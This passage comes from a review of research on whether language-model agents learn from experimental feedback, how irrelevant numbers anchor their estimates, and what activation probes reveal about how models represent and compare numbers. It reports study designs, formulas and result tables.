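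| Model | True outcomes | Shuffled outcomes |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 36.5 | 39.1 |
| Qwen-2-7B | 27.8 | 30.0 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 53.1 | 54.1 |

All three models did slightly better with false outcomes. Picking genes at random found 30.3 hits on average, so Qwen-2-7B apparently had no useful prior knowledge either. Claude did much better than chance, but its advantage seems to have come from prior knowledge.

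The outcomes did contain patterns that an agent could have used. Linear UCB, a simple statistical method, favours candidates whose predicted scores are high or uncertain. It found 84.2 hits on average, compared with 58.6 for the newer Claude Sonnet 4 with a tool for finding similar genes, and it won on all five datasets.

In another comparison, the statistical methods used Llama's internal representations of the genes, and the results were more mixed. One of these methods, a Gaussian process, found 147.8 hits on one dataset, where the Llama agent found 39.4, but it found fewer than the agent on three of the other four datasets. Gupta and colleagues also compared methods on molecules but ran the shuffle only on genes.

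### Later models that did worse without true results

Wainrib, Bodinier and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI Scientist Agents Learn from Lab-in-the-Loop Feedback?*, got a very different result. They used data from Cell Painting, a technique that stains cells with fluorescent dyes and measures their appearance. The agent had to find genes that affect one measured feature, such as the brightness of the nucleus. It chose 100 of about 8,000 genes in each of ten rounds. The researchers tested ten features and ran each condition ten times per feature:

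| Outcomes shown to the agent | Hits, Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Hits, Claude Sonnet 4.6 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 20.1 | 20.4 |
| Shuffled | not tested | 18.4 |
| True | 21.8 | 29.3 |

Random choice found 11.0 hits. With Sonnet 4.6, true outcomes increased the number of hits on all ten features, from 17.0 to 43.1 on one but only from 12.8 to 14.3 on another. The traces suggest that when the gene for one protein in a group that works together turned out to be a hit, the agent tested the genes for the rest of the group.

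The software did some of this work for the agent by counting the opening letters of the successful genes' names, listing the most common ones in the prompt and telling the model to look for similar names. Related genes often have similar names, so this is a strong hint. The shuffled condition used the same method, so the comparison still shows that correct outcomes mattered. But it tests the model and the hints together, and the baselines don't include a simple program that follows the name patterns without the model.

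Sonnet 4.5's gain may have been small partly because the model often proposed genes that weren't in the collection. These made up 45.3% of its proposals when it saw the outcomes and 33.3% when it saw none. For Sonnet 4.6 with true outcomes, the share was 9.1%. The software filled the empty places at random, so Sonnet 4.5 may have learned something from the outcomes but failed to act on it.

Edwards, De Brouwer and colleagues (2026), in *Biology-in-the-loop*, removed the outcomes instead of shuffling them. They used 20 CRISPR screens, experiments that switch many genes on or off to see which ones affect a cell. The models chose 100 genes in each of ten rounds and always saw which genes they had already tested. In one condition, they also saw which of those were hits. The scores below compare the number of hits with the number expected from random choice, so 4 means four times as many:

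| Model | With hit labels | Without hit labels | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 4.71 | 4.38 | 7% |
| GLM-5.1 | 4.00 | 3.65 | 9% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 3.86 | 3.55 | 8% |
| Kimi-K2.6 | 3.00 | 2.72 | 9% |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 2.65 | 2.32 | 12% |

All five models did only slightly worse without the labels. Even without them, Gemini found more than four times as many hits as random choice would. The true benefit of the labels may be somewhat larger, because all five models proposed more genes from outside the screen when they had labels, much as Sonnet 4.5 did.

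### Reassigned scores and the next proposal

Researchers can test whether an agent uses its results by changing them and checking whether the agent's next choice changes. Chan and Mora Jimenez (2026) did this with DeepSeek V4 Pro in *Prior or Feedback?*. The model chose settings for retraining a neural network that predicts how a fluid or wave develops over time. It had 20 attempts and received an error score after each.

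At points in the recorded runs, the researchers shuffled the scores among the settings already tried and asked the model for its next proposal. As a control, they left each score in place but rewrote it in scientific notation, for example 0.0129 as 1.29e-2.

They measured the change in a proposal $a$ across its 12 settings. Eight are numbers, which they rescaled to run from 0 to 1, and four are choices from a list:

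$$d(a,a') = \frac{1}{12}\left(\sum_{\text{numbers}} |a_j-a'_j| + \text{number of list choices that differ}\right)$$

Reassigning the scores to different settings moved the proposal by a median of 0.085 more than rewriting them did, about the distance produced by changing only one list choice (1/12, or about 0.083). The difference was positive in all 18 runs. Rewriting the scores had no more effect than asking the same question again. The model was therefore responding to which settings had which scores, not to how the digits looked.

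The model also started with useful knowledge. Its median first proposal, made before it saw any scores, beat 91.7% of randomly chosen settings. After 20 attempts, it had beaten a standard statistical optimizer in 35 of 36 comparisons. But Chan and Mora Jimenez caution that their experiment doesn't show that the model responded rationally to the scores or that its responses produced this advantage.

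### Could the agent have predicted its change of belief?

An agent can respond to every result and still give the results too much or too little weight. *LLM Sequential Decision Making Under Uncertainty in Biochemical Domains* (Akke, Yang and colleagues, 2026) tested five models for this, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6. The models chose which experiments to run, for example by selecting the ligand, base and solvent for a chemical reaction. Another model read each reasoning trace and estimated the probability the agent assigned to each option being part of the best combination.

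The test relies on a rule about rational belief. If $b_t$ is an agent's belief after round $t$, its expected change in the next round is zero:

$$\mathbb{E}[\,b_{t+1}-b_t \mid \text{everything known at round } t\,]=0$$

An agent that expects the next result to raise its confidence on average should already be more confident. Suppose it is 60% sure that ligand X is best. A good result would raise that to 80%, and a bad one would lower it to 20%. These numbers are consistent only if the agent thinks a good result has a two-thirds chance, because 2/3 × 80% + 1/3 × 20% = 60%. The agent then knows that its confidence will change, but the average change it expects is zero.

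Akke and colleagues looked for violations in two ways. First, they fitted a line to the changes in belief, plotted against the belief before each change. For a rational agent, the slope is zero. A positive slope means that belief in options the agent already favoured tends to rise further, which is a sign of entrenchment, or clinging to the prior. A negative slope means that belief in favoured options tends to fall back, which is a sign that the agent overreacted and later results corrected it.

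The other was to compare how far beliefs moved with how much uncertainty they removed. If $\pi_t$ is the list of probabilities after round $t$, the movement $m$ and the reduction in uncertainty $r$ are

$$m=\sum_t \lVert \pi_t-\pi_{t-1}\rVert^2, \qquad r=u_{\text{start}}-u_{\text{end}}, \qquad u=1-\sum_v \pi_v^2$$

where the last sum covers all the options. For a rational agent, $m$ and $r$ are equal on average. In the ligand example, with a single rival to X, both average 0.16. Here are two sequences that would raise suspicion if they were typical of an agent:

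| Belief that X is best | Movement | Reduction in uncertainty | Difference | Sign of |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60%, 90%, 60% | 0.36 | 0.00 | +0.36 | Overreaction |
| 60%, 70%, 80%, 90% | 0.06 | 0.30 | -0.24 | Entrenchment |

A rational agent will sometimes produce either sequence by chance, so the researchers averaged over 1,350 series of experiments.

The researchers also corrected for errors in reading the beliefs. If the judge reads a steady 60% as 70% in one round and as 60% in the next, the belief seems to jump and fall back, which looks like overreaction. To correct the slope, they used the reading from the round before, which has a separate error. To correct the movement, they estimated how much of it came from misreading and subtracted that amount. In a simulation of a perfectly rational agent with noisy readings, the uncorrected slope was -0.035 and the corrected slope was 0.002,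 indistinguishable from zero.

After these corrections, all five models still overreacted on every dataset where the researchers could estimate their beliefs. The models over-trusted a few early measurements, and their beliefs moved about three times as much after the first results as in later rounds.

Initial overconfidence could produce some of the same pattern. Suppose ligand X actually gives good results one time in three. The average belief after the experiment is then 1/3 × 80% + 2/3 × 20% = 40%, a fall of 20 points, even though the agent updated correctly each time. This probably isn't the whole explanation, because the signs of overreaction appeared in every round. They also appeared when the researchers replaced the chemistry with unrelated words, such as car and tree names, which left the models little prior knowledge to be overconfident about.

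### Why the studies disagree

Stronger models are one likely reason. Gupta and colleagues ran their shuffle on Claude 3.5 Sonnet and two small open models, while Wainrib and colleagues found a clear effect only with Sonnet 4.6. But the upgrade from Sonnet 4.5 changed many abilities at once, including how well the model kept to the list of genes. In the CRISPR screens, the 27-billion-parameter Qwen model gained as much from hit labels as Gemini did, so the benefit doesn't simply grow with overall ability.

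The size of the benefit also depends on the task. Wainrib and colleagues' hits often came from the same gene families, and their prompt included a summary of gene names that pointed the model towards them. Edwards and colleagues gave no such summary and found a much smaller benefit. The difference in tasks may also explain part of the contrast with Gupta and colleagues. If Claude 3.5 Sonnet had lost 37% of its hits after the shuffle, as Sonnet 4.6 did, its average would have fallen by about 20 hits, which would have been obvious. A loss of 8%, like that of Claude Opus 4.8 without labels, would have been about four hits. Gupta and colleagues averaged five runs per dataset, so they could easily have missed an effect that small.

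Akke and colleagues propose another explanation for the shuffle result. Their models tended to choose candidates similar to those already in the prompt, even though 92% of the reasoning traces mentioned exploring. Shuffling changes the scores but not the list of tested candidates, so a model could react to the scores and still search in much the same area. That might explain the small effect in the CRISPR screens, where the list also stayed the same. The explanation doesn't hold in general, because Wainrib and colleagues kept the list the same too, and Sonnet 4.6 did far worse.

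The studies also measure different things. DeepSeek's proposals changed when its scores did, but a changed proposal isn't necessarily a better one. Zeng and Luo (2026), in *Does reflective LLM feedback survive a wet-lab-scale label budget?*, had Claude Opus 5 adjust a program that predicts which protein variants work best and choose which variants to measure. In each of six rounds, the program received 96 new measurements. One version of the agent revised its choices every round and scored 0.391 on finding the best variants. Another made a single recommendation in the first round and scored 0.390. The program learned from the new measurements in both versions, so this result concerns only the value of the language model's revisions, and it doesn't rule out a small benefit from them.

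*FGSS-BO* (2026) reports a similarly unclear result from shuffling the outcomes for one part of an optimizer. True outcomes led to a slightly better final result on average than shuffled ones, but slower early progress. Neither difference was distinguishable from zero over six runs.

The best results in the CRISPR screens came from having Gemini choose the genes for the first three rounds and a small model choose them after that. Edwards and colleagues trained the small model on 1,349 past screens to learn how each outcome should change the next choice. By itself it scored 4.83, about the same as Gemini with labels, while the combination scored 5.67. Gemini was better at the start, when general knowledge of biology was most useful, and the small model improved more as outcomes accumulated.

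## Experiments with irrelevant numbers: anchoring

The experiments so far used numbers that were relevant to the answer, or would have been if they were correct. A prompt can also contain numbers unrelated to the question. In 1974, the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman spun a wheel of fortune in front of people and asked them to estimate the percentage of United Nations members that were African countries. People who saw the wheel stop at 65 gave higher estimates than people who saw it stop at 10. This effect of an irrelevant number on an estimate is called anchoring, and the number is called the anchor.

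### The anchoring index

To measure anchoring, researchers ask the same question many times, sometimes with a high anchor and sometimes with a low one, and calculate

$$A = \frac{\text{median}_{\text{high}} - \text{median}_{\text{low}}}{\text{anchor}_{\text{high}} - \text{anchor}_{\text{low}}}$$

If the anchors are 100 and 500 and the median estimates are 220 and 340, the anchoring index is 120/400, or 0.30. A model that ignores the anchor has an index of 0, and one that copies it has an index of 1. People usually score between 0.4 and 0.6, according to *Understanding the Anchoring Effect of LLM with Synthetic Data* (Huang, Bie and colleagues, 2025).

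The index corresponds to the weight in the formula for combining an estimate with a tool's number. If a model has its own estimate $m$ and gives the anchor $a$ a weight of $w$, it answers $(1-w)m + wa$. Because $m$ is the same under both anchors, it cancels out of the difference between the two answers, and the index equals $w$. In the example, the model behaves as if its own estimate were about 271 and it gave the anchor a weight of 30%.

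Whether an index of 0.30 is a mistake depends on where the number came from. A number from a wheel of fortune deserves no weight, so 0.30 is too high. But if the 100 and the 500 came from a tool that deserves a weight of 0.8, a model with an index of 0.30 gives the tool too little weight. A high index therefore shows a bias only if the number was uninformative.

The index can also hide what happens in individual runs. If a model copies the anchor in 60% of runs and answers 300 in the rest, its medians are 100 and 500 and its index is 1. If it copies the anchor in 40% of runs, both medians are 300 and its index is 0.

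### Fjords and slot machines

Huang and colleagues tested 11 models with a set of questions called SynAnchors. They chose questions whose answers the models were unlikely to know.

In 60 of the questions, the model had to make a comparison before giving an estimate. For example, it had to say whether Norway has more or fewer than 2,500 fjords, and then estimate the number. The researchers asked each question 100 times with a high anchor and 100 times with a low one. They counted a question as anchored if the two sets of answers differed significantly and the index was above 0.4.

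The other 40 questions came after an unrelated statement. "The slot machine stopped on 114" preceded a question about the weight of a pelican, for example. Here the researchers compared answers with and without the statement, and counted a question as anchored if the difference was significant and averaged more than 20%. These are the results for some of the models:

| Model | Average index, comparison questions | Anchored, comparison questions | Anchored, unrelated statements | Anchored, all questions |
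|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | 0.606 | 63.0% | 34.2% | 51.1% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.463 | 43.3% | 35.0% | 40.0% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 0.475 | 48.3% | 20.0% | 37.0% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.394 | 38.3% | 29.0% | 34.7% |
| GPT-4o | 0.340 | 36.7% | 12.8% | 27.3% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 0.278 | 31.7% | 15.0% | 25.0% |
| Qwen3-235B, with reasoning | 0.321 | 33.3% | 5.0% | 22.0% |

The unrelated statements had much less effect than the comparisons, especially on the stronger models. This may be because the comparisons look informative. Someone who asks whether Norway has more than 2,500 fjords probably thinks 2,500 is a sensible number to ask about, while a number on a slot machine clearly has nothing to do with the weight of a pelican.

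Neither measure accounts for the direction of the change. If a model's estimate of a pelican's weight is 6 kg without the slot machine and 4 kg with it, the difference counts towards anchoring, even though the answer moved away from 114. The difference for the unrelated statements also includes ordinary variation between runs. The significance test should screen out most changes that are only noise, but the figures still measure sensitivity to an extra number more than a pull towards it.

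The team also tested where in Llama-3.1-8B the anchor has its effect. They disrupted the model's internal activations and restored them one place at a time to see which ones brought back the original answer. The activations at the anchor mattered only in the layers before the middle of the network. Huang and colleagues conclude that anchoring is shallow and that later reasoning might dilute it. But the model may have already copied the anchor's influence to other parts of the text by the middle layers. The test also covered only ten questions.

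### Shifts in the probabilities of answers

Valencia-Clavijo (2025), in *Anchors in the Machine*, avoided the noise of repeated sampling by calculating the probability that a model would give each of the 101 whole-number answers from 0% to 100%. The prompts followed Tversky and Kahneman's experiment, with sentences such as "The roulette wheel landed on 65" and questions about groups of countries in the United Nations. The main measure was how much the model's average answer, weighted by probability, changed when a high anchor replaced a low one.

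The six models were small and are now old, with GPT-2 the earliest and Llama-2-7B the largest. The high anchor usually raised the average, but the amount varied widely between models. Valencia-Clavijo also removed parts of the prompt in every possible combination to estimate how much the anchor contributed to each answer's probability. A larger shift in the average didn't always come with a larger contribution from the anchor.

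Some of the shift could be repetition, because language models often make a number more likely after it has appeared in the text. Suppose a model copies the anchor 40% of the time and otherwise answers 30. With anchors of 10 and 65, its average answers are 22 and 44, a difference of 22 points for anchors 55 points apart. The ratio, 0.40, looks like a moderate pull on every answer but comes entirely from copying.

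### What the model already knows

A model's answers can be unaffected by an anchor on one kind of question and match it almost exactly on another. *Recognition, Simulation, and Refusal* (2026) tested gpt-oss-120b on general-knowledge questions, where the median anchoring index was 0.000, and on questions about invented quantities, where it was between 0.90 and 1.01, about twice the human figure. Telling the model that it was in an anchoring experiment did not lower the index for either kind of question.

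The paper acknowledges that copying the anchor may be rational when it is the only information in the prompt about a quantity that doesn't exist. But this depends on how the prompt introduces the number. A guess near 400 km is reasonable if the question is whether an invented river is longer than 400 km, but the model has no reason to use a 400 that came from a roulette wheel, even if it has no other information.

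A model's confidence also affects how susceptible it is to anchoring. *Localizing Anchoring Pathways in Language Models* (2026) describes an experiment by Owusu and Feldman (2026) in which models could resist an anchor when they were confident but wrong, and were susceptible when their confidence was low, even if they were accurate. An agent that is confidently wrong about Brindle Foods' margin might therefore resist a stray number and also reject the correct one.

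Jhang (2026), in *Multi-Estimate Elicitation Does Not Uniformly Debias Language Model Judgments*, tested whether a number's stated source changes its effect on a model's answers. The study used 50 questions with factual answers, and the anchors were 1.5 times the true value and the true value divided by 1.5. The prompt attributed the same number to an unrelated random-number generator in one condition and to a reliable reference source in the other. A model that uses evidence properly should ignore the random number and, unless it knows the answer, give some weight to the reference.

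Jhang calculated the index from logarithms, which suits quantities of very different sizes. If the true value is 300, the anchors are 450 and 200. A model that answers 330 with the high anchor and 270 with the low one has an index of ln(330/270)/ln(450/200), or about 0.25.

With the random numbers, Qwen3-8B had an average index of 0.946. Its typical estimate was more than twice as high after the high anchor as after the low one. gpt-oss-120b had an index of 0.039, which corresponds to a difference of about 3%. GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Sonnet 5.5 also had small indices.

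Some of these low scores may only show that a model had learned the answers. In a pilot, GPT-6.1 Sol and Gemini 3.8 Flash could already answer too many of the questions, so Jhang dropped the planned significance tests of their anchoring. A low score on familiar quantities can't predict how a model would handle an unfamiliar one. For example, gpt-oss-120b scored low here but copied anchors when the quantities were invented.

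### Do stronger and reasoning models anchor less?

In the SynAnchors results, the two reasoning models had the lowest overall anchoring rates, and larger models generally did better than smaller ones. In *How Does Cognitive Bias Affect Large Language Models?*, Takenami, Huang and colleagues (2025) also found less anchoring in reasoning models during simulated price negotiations, according to Jhang's review of earlier work. *Anchoring Bias in Generative AI* reports an anchoring index of 13.12% for GPT-4o and 5.67% for GPT-4.5 in a pricing scenario, while the other models gave the same answers whatever the anchor.

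However, Jhang cites experiments by Lou and Sun in which anchoring persisted in stronger GPT models. Neither step-by-step reasoning nor an instruction to ignore the anchor removed it.

SynAnchors provides only weak evidence on whether reasoning models are less prone to anchoring. The reasoning models DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen3-235B were anchored on 25% and 22% of questions, compared with about 27% for GPT-4o. These differences are small, and the models also differ in size, training and developer.

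In *The Long Road to the Same Answer*, Kraishan (2026) made a fairer comparison by pairing models from the same family. He tested Claude Haiku 4.5 and GPT-5.1 with reasoning on and off, and compared DeepSeek-R1 and a reasoning version of Qwen3 with their non-reasoning counterparts. The anchoring questions came from *A Comprehensive Evaluation of Cognitive Biases in LLMs* (2024). In these questions, the model first compares a quantity with a given number, then estimates the quantity on an 11-point percentage scale.

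All seven models shifted their answers towards the anchor, by an average of 0.163 of the scale (about 16 percentage points) compared with answers given without an anchor. This figure can't be compared with the human anchoring index of 0.4 to 0.6, because it doesn't account for how far away the anchor was. The shift did not reliably shrink as the models reasoned for longer.

The comparison between reasoning and ordinary models also showed no benefit from reasoning, but it averages anchoring with five other biases, such as loss aversion. Four of those five ran opposite to the human pattern in every model, so the average is a poor measure of anchoring. Only five questions tested anchoring, so a moderate benefit could easily have gone undetected. Among the seven models, the reasoning version of Qwen3 was the least anchored, at 0.11, and Claude without reasoning was the most anchored, at 0.20.

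Kraishan also found that asking for more reasoning didn't always produce it. GPT-5.1 used about 117 reasoning tokens per question, whatever the limit. Claude used an average of 620 when allowed 8,192. The results therefore don't show what would happen if these models reasoned at much greater length.

Stronger models probably anchor less on questions of fact, mainly because they know more of the answers. The evidence that reasoning protects a model from anchoring when it doesn't know the answer is much weaker. gpt-oss-120b, a reasoning model, still copied the anchor when the quantity was invented.

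### Remedies

Huang and colleagues tried several remedies on two small models. The one that did best had the model reason in two stages, first setting a standard to guide its thinking and then answering. These are the shares of all questions that were anchored:

| Remedy | Llama-3.1-8B | Qwen2.5-7B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 34.7% | 40.0% |
| Instruction to think carefully | 36.8% | 43.0% |
| Relevant background knowledge | 50.5% | 40.0% |
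| A second turn to refine the answer | 38.4% | 48.0% |
| Further training on unbiased answers | 33.3% | 37.0% |
| Reasoning in two stages | 24.7% | 40.8% |

Two-stage reasoning was the best remedy for Llama but not for Qwen. It helped only with comparison questions, where the share of anchored questions fell from 38.3% to 19.0% for Llama and from 43.3% to 34.5% for Qwen. With unrelated statements, the share rose from 29.0% to 33.3% for Llama and from 35.0% to 50.0% for Qwen. A stray number in a tool return is more like an unrelated statement than a comparison question, so this remedy might not help an agent much.

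Kraishan had more success with an instruction to restate every number in the prompt before answering. It reduced the average shift on all five anchoring questions, but only by 0.015, about a tenth of the effect. Two of the seven models did not improve, and the result was not quite statistically significant (p = 0.057).

In Huang and colleagues' experiment, by contrast, DeepSeek-R1 mentioned the anchor less often in its reasoning on questions where it was not anchored. The two findings are compatible, because a model that relies on a number may be more likely to mention it even if mentioning the number doesn't make the model rely on it more.

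Jhang tested a different approach, asking models for five estimates with weights and having a program average them. This reduced Qwen3-8B's index for random anchors from 0.946 to 0.338 but raised gpt-oss-120b's from 0.039 to 0.197. The typical gap between gpt-oss-120b's high-anchor and low-anchor estimates therefore grew from about 3% to 17%.

The method makes a model come up with other values, which may explain why Qwen improved if it would otherwise have copied the anchor. But a model that already has a good answer may choose the anchor as one of those other values. Jhang's experiment doesn't test this explanation, and the changes are descriptive averages that were not part of the planned significance tests for these two models. Developers would at least need to check the method on their model before using it.

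### Stray numbers in tool returns

These experiments mostly put the anchor in the question itself, often with an instruction to compare it with the answer. None of them delivered an irrelevant number through a tool call. AnchorBench, a 2026 test by Borjigin and colleagues, may come closer. Jhang says it separates plausible from irrelevant anchors and varies how they enter the prompt.

The nearest case in the other studies is an earlier score that arrives as data. In *Anchoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge Systems* (2026), eight models rated pieces of work, sometimes with an earlier score included in the metadata. Seven gave lower ratings with the anchored metadata than without it, and Claude Sonnet 4.5's fell the most, by 0.706 points. The prompt with the score also differed from the others in its wording, so the experiment doesn't isolate the effect of the number. And an earlier score can be real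 evidence of quality, in which case a judge should take some account of it. (A later section covers human reviewers who see a model's answer first.)

Forecasts raise the same difficulty. Bini, Cong and colleagues (2025), in *Behavioral Economics of AI*, showed models charts of a series and asked them to predict its next values. Each value in the series was partly a continuation of the last one:

$$x_t = \mu + \rho x_{t-1} + \epsilon_t$$

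where $\mu$ is a constant, $\rho$ is the persistence and $\epsilon_t$ is random noise. If the long-run average is 100, the latest value is 140 and the persistence is 0.5, the best forecast is 120. A model that takes the persistence to be 0.8 forecasts 132.

Smaller models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3 Haiku, trusted the latest value too much, as people do. Larger models of the same generation estimated the persistence more accurately. The mistake resembles anchoring, but it is a case of over-trust because the latest value is informative. A quoted share price is also informative, so an agent that keeps its forecast close to the current price may be using the best evidence it has.

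To test for anchoring in a tool return, a researcher would need a clearly irrelevant number. Suppose the lender's agent receives Brindle Foods' accounts for the last four quarters, which show revenue of about $200 million a quarter, and has to forecast next quarter's revenue. The return also includes the time the query took, either 150 or 250 milliseconds. If the median forecast were $198 million with the shorter time and $203 million with the longer one, the index would be 5/100, or 0.05, when it should be 0.

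The effect would probably be small in a strong model, because the agent has relevant figures to work from and the unrelated statements in SynAnchors had little effect on the best models. However, models in the Seoul experiment adopted wrong numbers from a code executor far more often than from a user, although the instructions also differed between the two cases. A number might therefore have more influence in a tool return than in a question.

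Anchoring also requires the agent to make an estimate. An agent that is asked only to report the third-quarter margin and reports the query time instead has misread the data. The agent is more exposed to anchoring when it has to forecast revenue, value a company or judge how large a loss might become.

The simplest precaution against clearly irrelevant numbers is to have software remove them before the model reads the return. Kate and colleagues found that cutting returns down to the necessary parts improved accuracy anyway. Software can easily drop a query time, but deciding whether to drop a competitor's margin or last year's revenue target is harder because those numbers may deserve some weight. The agent still has to judge how much.

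## What measurements inside the models show

Most of the experiments so far changed a model's input and compared its answers, so they don't show how the model computed them. Researchers can also study a model's activations, the long lists of numbers that each layer computes for each token. They can check whether the activations encode a number's value, and sometimes whether altering them changes the answer. Outsiders can't access the activations of commercial models, so most of this work uses open models with at most 32 billion parameters. The main exception is Anthropic, which publishes some traces from its own models.

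### From tokens to values

A model receives a number as tokens of one to three digits and represents these tokens with a wave-like code. In *Language Models Learn Universal Representations of Numbers*, Štefánik, Mickus and colleagues (2025) compared eight models from the Llama 3, OLMo 2 and Phi 4 families. They broke down each model's starting representations of number tokens into waves and ranked the waves by strength. The 63 strongest frequencies were the same in every model for number tokens, but not for other tokens.

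Waves can store a number in roughly the way a pair of dials can. Suppose one dial turns once every 10 numbers and the other once every 1,000. At 271, the fast dial is a tenth of a turn past its starting position, and the slow dial is 27.1% of a turn past its own. The fast dial separates 271 from 272, but it is in the same position at 281. The slow dial hardly moves between 271 and 272, but it is half a turn further on at 771. Together they identify the number exactly. Real models use many more waves, and their periods need not be round numbers.

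A linear probe is a formula that estimates a quantity from a weighted sum of a model's activations, with weights fitted on examples where the answer is known. Štefánik and colleagues fitted a probe that compares several such sums, $z_k$, with a set of waves. It gives every whole number $r$ from 0 to 999 a score:

$$\text{score}(r)=\sum_k z_k\,a_k\sin(f_k r+\phi_k)$$

Training sets the height $a_k$, frequency $f_k$ and starting point $\phi_k$ of each wave. The number with the highest score is the probe's reading.

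The team tried this on six models, using arithmetic and ordinary sentences about times, medicine and cooking. On numbers absent from its training data, the probe recovered the exact number more than 90% of the time in most layers. Most of the poor results came from the first and last layers. The team compared training texts in only one model. In that model, a probe trained on artificial arithmetic prompts worked poorly on ordinary sentences, while a probe trained on sentences worked on both.

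Štefánik and colleagues cite Levy and Geva (2025), who could read a number's last digit from the activations with high accuracy. The two findings are consistent, because a wave that repeats every 10 numbers carries the last digit. A code of this kind might also explain copying errors such as Qwen3-8B's 0.704 for 0.714, where only one digit is wrong, but nobody appears to have traced that error.

### Approximate size, and answers that don't use it

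Yuchi, Du and Eisner (2026), in *LLMs Know More About Numbers than They Can Say*, trained linear probes to estimate a number's overall size instead of its exact value. The probes predicted the number's logarithm from the activations at its last token. On artificial prompts that paired a number in ordinary notation with one in scientific notation, the best probe for Mistral-7B had a median error of about 2.3%. On scientific papers, the median error was 19.06%.

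For quarterly revenue of $200 million, those errors would be about $4.6 million and $38 million. Brindle's revenues of $190 million and $200 million differ by 5%, so the probe for scientific papers usually couldn't tell them apart. It also couldn't detect Brindle's loss, because the logarithm of a number's size leaves out the minus sign.

The 2.3% makes the model look somewhat better than it is, because the probe had adapted to very specific prompts, as Yuchi and colleagues acknowledge. A probe trained only on ordinary notation explained more than 99% of the variation in size on that notation, but only 56% on scientific notation. The 19.06% may be too pessimistic, though. Numbers in papers have many roles, and the researchers suggest that models may store them in different parts of the activations, where a single linear probe can't reach them all. Štefánik and colleagues got better results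 from ordinary sentences, which supports this, although their numbers had no more than three digits.

Yuchi and colleagues then asked the models which of two numbers was larger, for example 5.7 × 10² or 580. They also trained a linear probe to predict the right choice from the activations at the end of the question. The last column below gives the models' own accuracy after further training on such questions:

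| Model | Model's answer | Probe | Model's answer after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | 50.00% | 96.44% | 95.69% |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 55.06% | 94.81% | 96.44% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 64.19% | 97.38% | 84.06% |
| Qwen3-8B | 70.00% | 98.88% | 96.19% |

Mistral-7B scored exactly 50%, the same as guessing, because it almost always chose the second number, whatever the values. GPT-4.1, a much larger model, answered 94.19% correctly. The same models made no mistakes when both numbers were in the same notation.

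The comparison slightly favors the probe, which was trained on many examples, while the model had only one worked example in its prompt. After ordinary training on the task, two of the models in the table scored within three points of their probes and one scored higher than its probe. So the activations held enough information for a correct answer, but part of the gap reflects how few examples the models were given.

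A better internal comparison seemed to improve accuracy. When seven models were trained to make the comparison easier for a probe to read, as well as to answer correctly, their average accuracy rose from 91.61% to 94.83%, although Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct's fell by about half a percentage point.

These results don't show that a model uses the size that a probe can read. As Yuchi and colleagues put it, "Probing reveals representation, not usage." The Seoul team's classifier separated correct calculator results from altered ones almost perfectly, but that doesn't show that the model uses the difference either. To test whether a model uses such information, researchers have to change the activations and see whether the answer changes too.

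### Why 900 g and 1.2 kg make a hard pair

In *Language Models Compare Quantities Using Number-specific and Unit-specific Heuristics*, Sasaki, Kamoda and colleagues (2026) found that models comparing quantities with units rely heavily on two separate cues: which number is larger, and which unit is larger. The reliable way to compare 900 g with 1.2 kg is instead to convert both to the same unit, which gives 900 g and 1,200 g.

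They describe how close a pair is by its margin. For quantities with numbers $r_1$ and $r_2$ and units of size $s_1$ and $s_2$, the margin is

$$\underbrace{\log_{10} r_1-\log_{10} r_2}_{\text{number difference}}+\underbrace{\log_{10} s_1-\log_{10} s_2}_{\text{unit difference}}$$

A positive margin means that the quantity on the left is larger. These are the margins for 900 g and 1.2 kg and for three variations:

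| Pair | Number difference | Unit difference | Margin | Heavier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 900 g, 1.2 kg | +2.875 | -3 | -0.125 | 1.2 kg |
| 1,300 g, 1.2 kg | +3.035 | -3 | +0.035 | 1,300 g |
| 900 g, 1.2 t | +2.875 | -6 | -3.125 | 1.2 t |
| 900 kg, 1.2 g | +2.875 | +3 | +5.875 | 900 kg |

With 900 kg and 1.2 g, the larger number has the larger unit, so the number and the unit both point to the same answer. With 900 g and 1.2 t, they point to different answers, but the difference in units is so large that it should decide the comparison. With 900 g and 1.2 kg, the two cues nearly cancel out. Accuracy fell sharply for pairs with margins between about -0.2 and 0.2, where one quantity is at most 1.6 times the other. It fell for both length and mass, and in both metric and imperial units.

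The pairs in the top two rows show why the cues aren't enough. In both, the left side has the larger number and the right side has the larger unit, so a model that used only those two facts would give the same answer both times and get one wrong.

When Qwen3-4B-Base compared close pairs of metric lengths, two cues, which number was larger and which unit was larger, together explained 76% of the variation in its preference. The margin between the lengths explained only 2%, partly because it hardly varies among close pairs. But the model's preference evidently depended on which side had the larger number, which it wouldn't if the model converted units exactly. Across all pairs, the two cues explained 82% of the variation and the margin explained 69%.

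To test whether the cues cause the answer, Sasaki and colleagues trained a method to find the parts of the activations that correspond to the number difference and the unit difference, then replaced those parts with activations from other prompts. Suppose the model has chosen 1.2 kg over 900 g. The researchers insert the number difference from a prompt with 500 and 5, which is +2, and the unit difference from a prompt where both units are kilograms, which is 0. The sum is now positive, so if the account is right, the model should switch to 900 g, the quantity on the left.

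Answers changed as predicted more often with this pair of cues than with any alternative tested, including the two quantities converted to a common scale. The common-scale version still did better than chance, so the models also seem to do some conversion. The effect was strongest at the last token of the second unit, where the model first has all the information it needs.

The models in these tests answered immediately. A model that first writes out "1.2 kg is 1,200 g" would probably avoid many of the errors, but the researchers left long written reasoning to future work. The simplest precaution is to have tools return comparable quantities in the same unit. The researchers did not test amounts of money, but an agent comparing a loss of "$900 thousand" with a limit of "$1.2 million" faces the same kind of conflict as one comparing grams with kilograms.

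### The pathways that carry an anchor

Interventions can also show how an irrelevant number influences a model's answer. *Localizing Anchoring Pathways in Language Models* tested four Qwen and Llama models with 7 or 8 billion parameters on 100 multiple-choice questions. Each prompt opened with a number from a slot machine. For example, if the true answer was 27 days, the slot machine might show 15 or 49, and the nine answer choices ran from 15 to 49. A control version replaced the slot machine number with a row of Xs of the same token length.

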